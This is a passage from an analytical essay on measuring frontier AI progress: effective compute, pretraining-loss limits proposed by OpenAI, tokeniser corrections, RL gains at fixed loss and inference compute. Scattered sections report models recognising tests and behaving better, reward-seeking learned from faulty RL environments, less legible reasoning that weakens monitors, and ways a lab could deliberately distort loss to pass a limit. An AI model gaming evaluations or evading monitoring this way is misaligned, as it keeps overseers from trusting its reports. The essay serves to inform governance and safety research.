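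Frequent measurement can introduce another error if the lab multiplies the results together, because a method's gain can change with the size of the run. Suppose last year's method had a gain of 4.2 over the original reference in runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have a gain of 6 in runs of 10²⁶, like lab B's. This year's model matches what last year's method would achieve with 10²⁶ FLOP, so its effective compute relative to the original reference is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the lab uses last year's recorded multiplier instead, it gets 4.2 × 10²⁶, which is 30% too low. The error can grow with each further multiplication.

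Two labs also can't compare gains that each has measured against its own earlier methods. A lab that improved threefold in a year may have started from poor methods and still be behind one that improved twofold. To compare them, someone would have to place both labs' models on the same curve, ideally one for a published training method that anyone could reproduce. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, reference runs of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would cost less than $8 million in total. Any frontier lab could afford this, but the largest reference run would still be less than a tenth the size of the record run, so the curve above 10²⁵ FLOP would have to be extrapolated.

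## Pretraining loss as a common measure across labs

A lab that only wants to know which of two models is ahead can skip the reference curve and compare their pretraining losses directly. Loss falls when a lab trains with more compute and when it uses compute more efficiently, so the comparison accounts for both. The lab doesn't need to know how large its rival's training run was or how the rival's methods work. Under a loss-based version of the largest-run rule, a lab would count as showing restraint if none of its pretrained models predicts text better than the best one so far.

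Until recently, nobody could have applied such a rule, because labs kept their losses secret. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, along with a proposal for common limits based on them. Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days later.

### What loss measures

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

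L = −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69. Testers use held-out text, which the lab has kept out of the training data, because a model could score well on training text by memorising it.

OpenAI calls pretraining loss average log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He starts from the fact that prediction and compression are equivalent, because the higher the probability a model gives to a token, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it. In his view, the many techniques labs use are mostly ways of using the intelligence that comes from training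 one very good compressor.

A limit on loss also lasts longer than a limit on compute, because it blocks a pretrained model of a given quality however little compute was used to train it. Regulators would have to keep lowering a compute limit as methods improved. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity was much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

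Loss also has some of the convenience of compute, because a lab can use a scaling law to forecast a run's final loss from smaller runs, and can measure the loss during the run. The lab therefore has some warning before it passes a limit, which it wouldn't have if the limit were based on the finished model's benchmark scores.

### OpenAI's figures and proposed limits

OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on held-out code from its own codebase. The table gives some of the results, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

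| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki's window for further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small because much of any program is easy to predict, and all of these models predict those parts correctly. The improvement comes from the harder tokens, where the right prediction depends on what the code is for.

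The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the core paragraph of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once models enter the window between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them.

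He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before they cross it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. He adds that perplexity could measure general intelligence no matter how much of the development process AI has taken over. Once AI does most of that work, the number of researchers or working hours would be a poor measure of a lab's progress.

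Pachocki's limit on loss would be a fixed number that applies to everyone until they reach a safety milestone. Under the restraint rule, a lab that only wants to stay behind the frontier would instead compare its loss with the current record. The same measurements would work for both.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names: labs are hard to compare, perplexity is far removed from tests that people can act on, progress also happens outside pretraining, and perplexity has an unknown floor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

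The floor on loss is the irreducible error, E, in the scaling law. The higher the floor, the larger the share of the error above it that a given drop in loss removes. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of the error above the floor. If the floor is 0.40, it has removed 22%.

The gap between loss and usable tests is a bigger problem for anyone who has to choose a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI knows that its mathematical results began at around 0.76 only because it has already trained such a model. A lab comparing itself with the record avoids this problem because it only needs to know whose loss is lower.

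### An acceleration or a recovery

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits OpenAI's loss curve with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

At the earlier pace, OpenAI would need roughly three or four years to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's window, compared with five or six months at the later pace. The later pace is based on only about nine months of models, so the forecast depends heavily on why the pace increased.

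Pachocki thinks that fundamental advances in pretraining could come in similarly quick succession as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he expects AI to contribute to these discoveries. If AI also caused the acceleration of 2026, that acceleration could well continue.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, a failure that *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) describes as common knowledge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then did a series of larger runs with computing power it had not been able to use well before. There was time for this, since five or six months passed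 between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four. The post doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

OpenAI's figures fit that account fairly well. GPT-5.2 was still at about GPT-4's loss, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5. Some of the progress in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI's main models to a level it had already reached. But GPT-4.5 was at 0.876, and most of the fall since GPT-5.2 was below that. Explaining the whole fall as a recovery would require assuming that OpenAI had many improvements waiting to be used.

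If it did, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. Assuming the mathematics model dates from the autumn of 2026, loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 for that model, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice the pace METR found before the bend and about a quarter of the pace after it. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the window in one and a half to two years.

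The recovery can't fully explain faster progress across the industry, since METR also found faster growth in Anthropic's capability scores. Still, gw's explanation seems the better starting point for OpenAI's curve, with some real acceleration as well.

The bend may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve's shape. He also worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would cover more text and be harder to predict. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, so GPT-4o would be an improvement on GPT-4 despite their similar reported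 figures. The early part of the curve would be steeper than METR estimated and the bend less sharp.

### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. It falls over time, as OpenAI's does, and 机器之心 reports a large drop for the internal model from November 2026. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit. oaoage summarises his three objections:

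1. Loss does not register the gains from reinforcement learning.
2. A lab can change its loss through the way it sets up training or the format of the test.
3. A limit on loss would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

His point about missing gains is correct. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that scores at a fixed loss have risen about half as fast as the frontier among reasoning models with public weights. Loss also doesn't reflect the benefit of long reasoning at inference, since OpenAI found that letting a model reason first doesn't lower its perplexity.

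A lab could therefore keep its pretraining loss above the lowest on record and still advance the frontier, so loss alone is not enough to test restraint. It is still useful, because a lab with the lowest loss has advanced pretraining, whatever it does afterwards, and any later reinforcement learning starts from a stronger base.

The worry that a pretraining limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning is harder to assess. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, including results it gets in ways nobody intended. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that labs under a limit would rely on it more despite these alignment problems, and would meanwhile accumulate better pretraining methods to use later. But labs already have strong commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, and nobody has shown how much a limit would add to that incentive. Larsen and colleagues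 think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit would leave the most important route open whether or not labs shifted their effort.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Each of these is closer than loss to what people worry about, but capability scores have their own problems of test selection and tuning, and a model might conceal its ability to evade monitoring.

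### Why the two curves have different scales

Plotting the OpenAI and Anthropic curves on one chart would not show which company is ahead, because each company measured loss on its own code. The same model would get a lower loss on a codebase full of standard configuration files than on one full of unusual algorithms, because the configuration files are easier to predict. oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

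The companies also use different tokenisers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one tokeniser treats "chocolate" as a single token and a model gives it a probability of 20%, for a loss of 1.61. Another tokeniser splits it into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives "choc" 25% and then, having seen "choc", gives "olate" 80%. The whole word still has a probability of 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% and a total loss of 1.61, but the average loss per token halves to 0.80 even though the prediction is no better.

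Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser. A byte stores one letter of ordinary English text. The formula is:

loss per byte = (number of tokens × loss per token) / number of bytes

Suppose two labs test their models on the same text, which is one million bytes long:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 320,000 |
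| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200,000 | 208,000 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Lab B appears to be well ahead on loss per token, but lab A is 4% better on loss per byte. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, lab B would have to stop while lab A, which has the better model, could continue. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* makes the same correction by dividing one model's total loss by the other's token count. In this example, lab B's loss would be 208,000 / 250,000 = 0.83 per lab A token, compared with 0.80 for lab A.

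Davidmanheim complained that a naive limit would make Anthropic look closer to any fixed bar, and that others shouldn't have to explain why a proposed rule needs adjusting. OpenAI employees quickly answered that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the arithmetic, and the phrase "based on perplexity and other measurements" allows for the adjustment.

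However, counting bytes doesn't help when the texts differ. Lab A's 0.200 on its own code and lab B's 0.208 on different code wouldn't show which model was better. Larsen and colleagues think that a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for testing all the frontier companies. The dataset would have to stay secret, since a lab that trained on it would get an artificially low loss, and be large enough to distinguish models with similar losses.

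The choice of text would still favour some labs. A model that trained on more code will predict code better, and Raschka notes that deciding how much code to include is part of ordinary pretraining work. A shared dataset could cover several kinds of text, with the loss on each reported separately. The choice of text might matter less for measuring trends, because Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and miscellaneous pretraining data. But differences that leave a trend across many models intact can still reverse the order of two models with similar losses.

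The testers would also have to standardize the format. A model predicts the last line of a program more easily if it has read the whole file than if it has read only the few lines before it, so two labs that show their models different amounts of context will get different losses on the same text. The testers would also need access to the pretrained model from before reinforcement learning. Labs seldom release that version, so outsiders can't simply measure a competitor's loss through its public product.

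### Making the score worse on purpose

A limit on loss, or a rule about staying behind the record, would give companies a reason to make their models look worse on tests, whereas they usually try to make them look better. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

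A subtler version could move a model across Pachocki's window. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.67, and its developer trains it to assign a probability of one in a billion to some harmless kind of token that makes up one token in 500. Each of these tokens has a loss of 20.7, which adds about 0.04 to the average. The reported loss is 0.71, but the model remains just as useful for almost everything.

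A lab could also raise its model's loss by making the model less confident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity, because perplexity also depends on confidence. If a model lowers the probability of a correct token from 90% to 60%, that token is still the most likely one, but the loss on it rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

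In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a lab could surely raise perplexity easily while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought pretraining perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives.

Larsen and colleagues would rely on technical auditors to read the pretraining code and inspect the datasets, which should reveal anything as crude as the missing Z. The auditors might also train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company had hidden. This would probably work against artificial caution, since the model still ranks the tokens correctly and only its confidence needs to be restored. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would notice egregious gaming and that the standard could improve over time.

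They worry more about ambiguous cases. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in the middle of a passage, instead of predicting only the next token. It might adopt an unusual tokeniser, or train on data that raises the model's loss in a way that is hard to undo. Any of these could have a legitimate purpose, so an auditor who found one would have to judge the company's motives as well as its code.

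They still favour a loss limit, even as Pachocki stated it, if a reasonable third party applies it. Pachocki did not say who that would be. They consider it weaker than other ways of slowing AI development, mainly because it does not restrict post-training or the discovery of new methods.

A lab that uses loss only to check itself has no motive to distort its own score, so it could do without auditors. It would still need its rivals' scores on the same text, but OpenAI and Anthropic have so far each published results only on their own code.

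## Reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model

Even a perfect comparison of pretraining losses shows only which lab has the better base model. A lab could do no new pretraining for a year, so that its loss stayed the same, and still advance the frontier through reinforcement learning (RL).

### How rewarded attempts make a model more capable

RL works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that has to pass a set of tests. In a simple version, training repeats this loop many thousands of times:

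1. The model writes several separate attempts at a task, say 16. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for all 16.
4. It then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more probable and the tokens in the worse ones less probable.

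In symbols, the adjustment is:

change in weights ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ ln p(attemptᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. If two of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.125, so each right attempt counts for +0.875 and each wrong one for −0.125. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every term is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks the model solves some of the time.

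Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require more pretraining. The base model's training text included textbooks, proofs and programmers' discussions of bugs, so the model can already produce good reasoning occasionally. But pretraining trained it to continue text as people typically would, including their mistakes and skipped steps. RL makes the model use more often the habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or going back after an error.

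Small improvements in reliability compound over a long task. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the solution 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. Even if the model could already do every step before RL, a user would see it go from usually failing the problem to usually solving it.

### Models with the same pretraining loss

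The cleanest published comparison is between GPT-4o and o1. According to 机器之心, both have a pretraining loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's code, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. Epoch's separate index shows a similar gap, from 128.8 to 142.7. A gap of that size is more than two years of progress at the pace of models without reasoning, but o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o.

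Other pairs show smaller gains. The DeepSeek scores in this table are from Epoch AI, and the rest are on Anthropic's index:

| Earlier and later model | Earlier score | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 127 | 142.5 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 130 | 140.5 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 169.9 | 174.6 | 4.7 |

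The two Sonnet models have the same loss on Anthropic's code, 0.279, and the two Fable models are almost equal at 0.250 and 0.248. Equal losses show only that two models' bases predict text equally well, so the models could still have different bases. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 definitely share a base, because the company trained R1 from V3's base model and published its method.

RL probably did not produce all of these gains, since a developer can also improve a model by fine-tuning it on better examples. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic released a non-reasoning upgrade that people call Claude 3.6, which scored 132.9 at the same loss. The larger step, of 7.6 points, came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so their scores combine the effects of RL with those of the extra compute used at inference. These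 effects are hard to separate because RL makes the long reasoning useful.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when pretraining loss stays the same. The study covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured how well each model's base predicted text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected for differences between tokenisers, and fitted this equation:

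ECI score = a + b · (loss of the base model) + c · (release date)

The constant c, the number of points gained per year at a fixed loss, was 6.9 (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). A developer whose base models had stopped improving could still have gained about 7 points a year, roughly as fast as the best non-reasoning models improved.

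The equation fits well (R² = 0.90), but c includes every improvement that isn't reflected in the base model's loss. Fine-tuning, imitation of stronger models and longer reasoning all count towards the 6.9 points, so RL's own contribution is smaller. On the other hand, all 19 models are reasoning models, so the study leaves out the initial jump from a model like GPT-4o to one like o1.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, is missing because it did not fit on the available machine. Restricting the data to a single lab moved the estimate more than other changes did, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

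Ivanov concludes from this estimate that a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the pace of progress. That assumes post-training would continue as before. If labs moved their pretraining budgets into RL, the cap would slow progress less. But if RL eventually stops working without better base models, a long-lasting cap could slow progress by more than half. The equation doesn't distinguish between these cases, since it adds the same number of points per year to a weak base model as to a strong one.

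### The speed-up since 2024

If RL adds this much, capability should have started to grow faster when labs began using it heavily, and it did, though the timing fits only roughly. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's task-length measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, five months after the first change and one month before the second.

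Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to earlier data and compares how well they predict later results, which avoids relying on an exact date. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

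The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. One would expect this pattern if RL caused the speed-up, although Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Epoch also notes that RL, longer reasoning and greater inference compute all arrived within a few months.

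A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread by a pseudonymous writer, examined the labs separately and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, then also sped up to about twice that pace. nostalgebraist argues that if AI's help with research had caused a second, separate acceleration, one might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its original pace. Instead, each company doubled its pace once. Large-scale RL may therefore explain both accelerations, with its effect reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

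Epoch's public scores show Anthropic's later break in trend. Anthropic's best score rose about 9 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

But RL is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, well before the break, so RL can explain the break only if Anthropic's use of it became large later. Its base models also improved over the same period. Their loss had been flat across three Sonnet releases, then dropped from 0.279 to 0.250 by April 2026. METR also had access to internal data that nostalgebraist lacked, and Mowshowitz reads its findings as showing that AI's own research work caused most of the acceleration.

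Which of these explanations is right does not matter much for the largest-run rule. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and none of the other explanations requires a record run.

### Whether counting RL compute rescues the rule

The obvious fix is to count RL compute toward the size of a training run. How much this helps depends on how large the RL budget is relative to pretraining.

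Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of R1, added only about 20% to total training compute. R1 scored 6.6 points above V3. If 14 points correspond to a 24-fold increase in compute times efficiency, as assumed earlier, that gain is equivalent to using about 4.5 times the compute. Some of it came from other post-training and longer answers, but the gain is still far out of proportion to the added compute.

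A lab at the limit could easily fit in RL on this scale by pretraining with 83% of the record compute and using the rest for RL. Under the scaling law with α at 0.05, the smaller pretraining run would raise the base model's removable error by only about 0.9%. The lab would have counted every operation and complied with the rule, and its model would be much better than if it had used the whole allowance for pretraining.

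RL has its own scaling curve, which is why the first part of the budget is so valuable. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, about half as steeply as it does for inference compute. Models typically go from 20% to 80% on such a test with 100 times the inference compute. The same gain from RL would therefore take about 10,000 times the RL compute, with each factor of ten adding 15 percentage points.

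Suppose a lab pretrains a base model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and RL with 10²² FLOP raises its accuracy to 20%. The following table extends the line from that point. The numbers are only an illustration, and accuracy has to level off as it approaches 100%.

| RL compute (FLOP) | Pretraining and RL together (FLOP) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.0001 × 10²⁶ | 20% |
| 10²³ | 1.001 × 10²⁶ | 35% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | 50% |
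| 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 65% |
| 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 80% |

The first thousandfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy by 45 percentage points and total training compute by 10%. The next tenfold increase raises accuracy by another 15 points and total training compute by 82%. Counting RL compute therefore makes almost no difference to the rule for the first increase but a large difference for the second.

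Counting compute therefore helps when RL budgets are very large. If the record were 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lab in the table could not take the last step without breaking the rule. Some labs reached very large RL budgets quickly. Outside observers thought that xAI used almost as much compute for RL as for pretraining in Grok 4, released in July 2025. Grok 4 scored 146.9 on Epoch's index, 7.8 points above Grok 3, which probably had the same or a similar base. DeepSeek gained almost as much with a far smaller share of RL compute, though the companies' methods and starting points differ too much for a precise comparison.

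Labs also can't repeat the rapid early growth of RL. A lab that starts with RL at 1% of pretraining compute and increases it tenfold every four months reaches the level of pretraining after eight months. The next tenfold increase would multiply its total training compute by 5.5. Some observers predicted in 2025 that the speed-up from RL would fade at this point, after moving the long-term trend forward by less than a year. It had not faded by late 2026. The record on Epoch's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. Better pretraining contributed to this gain, so it doesn't prove that RL alone can sustain that rate.

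Some Claude models of 2026 advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations of pretraining and RL combined, far fewer than the largest runs used. They are the best evidence that training compute is an unreliable test of whether a lab has advanced the frontier, even when RL is counted.

Few published figures show how frontier labs split compute between RL and pretraining. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company now reports publicly. If every lab published RL and pretraining compute separately, outsiders could at least tell which of the two cases a new model belonged to.

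### Whether further RL gains need a better base model

Some people who accept all of this evidence still think that pretraining sets a limit. RL can only reward successes that occur, and a weak base model may never produce one on a hard task. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73%, so the model usually gets something to learn from. If it solves the task on 0.01% of attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and almost all the compute used on the task is wasted. A better base model that succeeds more often could make the same task useful for training.

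A developer can partly get around this problem by starting with easier tasks and moving to harder ones as the model's success rate on them rises, or by rewarding partial progress. These methods help only if the model can get from what it can already do to the hard task in small steps. A base model that lacks the relevant knowledge won't acquire it from a signal of right or wrong.

The data show that better base models matter, but they don't show that RL has stopped improving existing ones. In Ivanov's study, the base model's loss strongly predicted the final score, and improvement at a fixed loss accounted for only about half the pace of progress. GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run also gave it a clear lead over GPT-4o without reasoning. Yet the Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months at a constant loss, or about 15 points a year, which matched the pace of the whole frontier.

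OpenAI's experience in 2026 also casts doubt on the idea that better bases make RL much more productive. If they did, the company's rapid progress in pretraining should have led to a similarly rapid rise in capability. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated as much as its improvement in loss. The scores may still catch up, since labs need time to adapt their RL to a new base.

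There is probably a limit to how much reinforcement learning can improve an unchanged base model, but it is probably some distance away. A lab that wants to show restraint can't rely on this limit, because even one more year of gains from an old base model could be enough to pass the frontier.

### What labs would do under a limit on pretraining alone

Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining loss would push labs toward worse ways of building models. A lab that couldn't improve its base model would have a reason to apply very intensive RL to a smaller, cheaper one. It might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where a limit on pretraining wouldn't apply. This would be hard to police, because the lab would be running much the same operations under a different label.

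Kaplan argues that this would be more dangerous, partly because the rewards in RL can be faulty. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, where models attempt tasks and receive scores. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, more intensive training strengthens that behaviour, and a model may learn to seek high scores in general. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Pretraining has a simpler objective, and Kaplan thinks that better base models generalise more easily from alignment training.

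Anthropic supported this with scores from automated alignment audits of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest base to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend is consistent, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was in a test, which may be why it behaved better. The worry is also about the amount of RL, but the comparison varies the base model. It suggests that a larger base is better behaved after similar post-training. To show that a limit would make models more dangerous, someone would have to train the same base with moderate and with very intensive RL and compare the results.

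Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If that holds at the frontier, a lab that responded to a limit by adding more kinds of RL environment would make Kaplan's problem worse.

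OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned about pretraining, because it has found that models with lower pretraining loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had more control over its reasoning than earlier models. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as the models they watch do. He judges unrestrained RL to be the greater risk, but nobody has measured the two risks on a common scale.

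If RL counts towards the total, the largest-run rule would push labs towards RL less strongly than a limit on loss would, because an operation used for RL would take up as much of the allowance as one used for pretraining. A lab would still put more of its compute into RL wherever RL added more capability per operation, but it would do that without a rule too.

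## Capability demonstrations that rely on heavy inference compute

A model's best results may depend on how much compute somebody uses to run it after training ends. The largest-run rule excludes that compute, even in the version that counts reinforcement learning. In autumn 2026, a startup's system solved a well-known open problem in quantum computing on its third day of work, using a model that another company had trained but not released. It isn't obvious which company advanced the frontier, or when.

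### Ways to use more compute on one task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. A model that writes more tokens before it answers has more chances to notice a mistake and backtrack. It can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on very long tasks developers use context compaction, in which the model replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues.

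A developer can also have the model make many attempts and select one answer, but the result depends heavily on how the answer is selected. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 20% of attempts and one particular wrong answer on 30%. If the developer picks the most common answer, making more attempts increases the chance that the wrong one is selected. If a program can recognise the right answer, 16 attempts are enough to find it 97% of the time.

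A checker helps even more when it can check parts of a solution. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It will get the whole proof right once in ten billion tries. If software checks each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 short tries in all. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, makes this kind of search possible in mathematics.

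Finally, a developer can run a team of agents, copies of a model that divide up a problem or try different approaches in parallel. But adding agents may not make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli objects to economic models of research in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. These economic models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore treats the range of tasks that an AI can do separately from the amount of work it does per unit of compute; more copies mainly increase the amount of work.

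The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared some of these methods in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). It gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, and let them submit up to 999 answers. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark. Separate attempts helped most on questions about medicine and expert knowledge. They helped least on tasks such as programming, where a model works in one computer environment throughout, presumably because each new attempt loses the earlier progress.

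### The exchange rate between training and inference

If inference compute can raise scores, a lab can use it to make up for a smaller training run. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques for making this trade. They found that a developer could typically cut training compute by a factor of ten in exchange for 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Where answers were easy to check, the cut could reach a factor of about a thousand, for about a million times as much inference compute.

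Those figures come from before reasoning models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a newer one that agrees with them: each tenfold saving in training compute costs a factor of 10^1.4, or about 25, at inference. For a fixed score, with C as training compute and I as inference compute per task, this means:

I ∝ C^(−1.4)

A lab with equally good methods and a training run one-third the size of the record could match the record-holder's scores by using about 4.7 times as much inference compute per task. With a run half the size of the record, it would need 2.6 times as much. Any well-funded lab can afford the extra compute for a demonstration.

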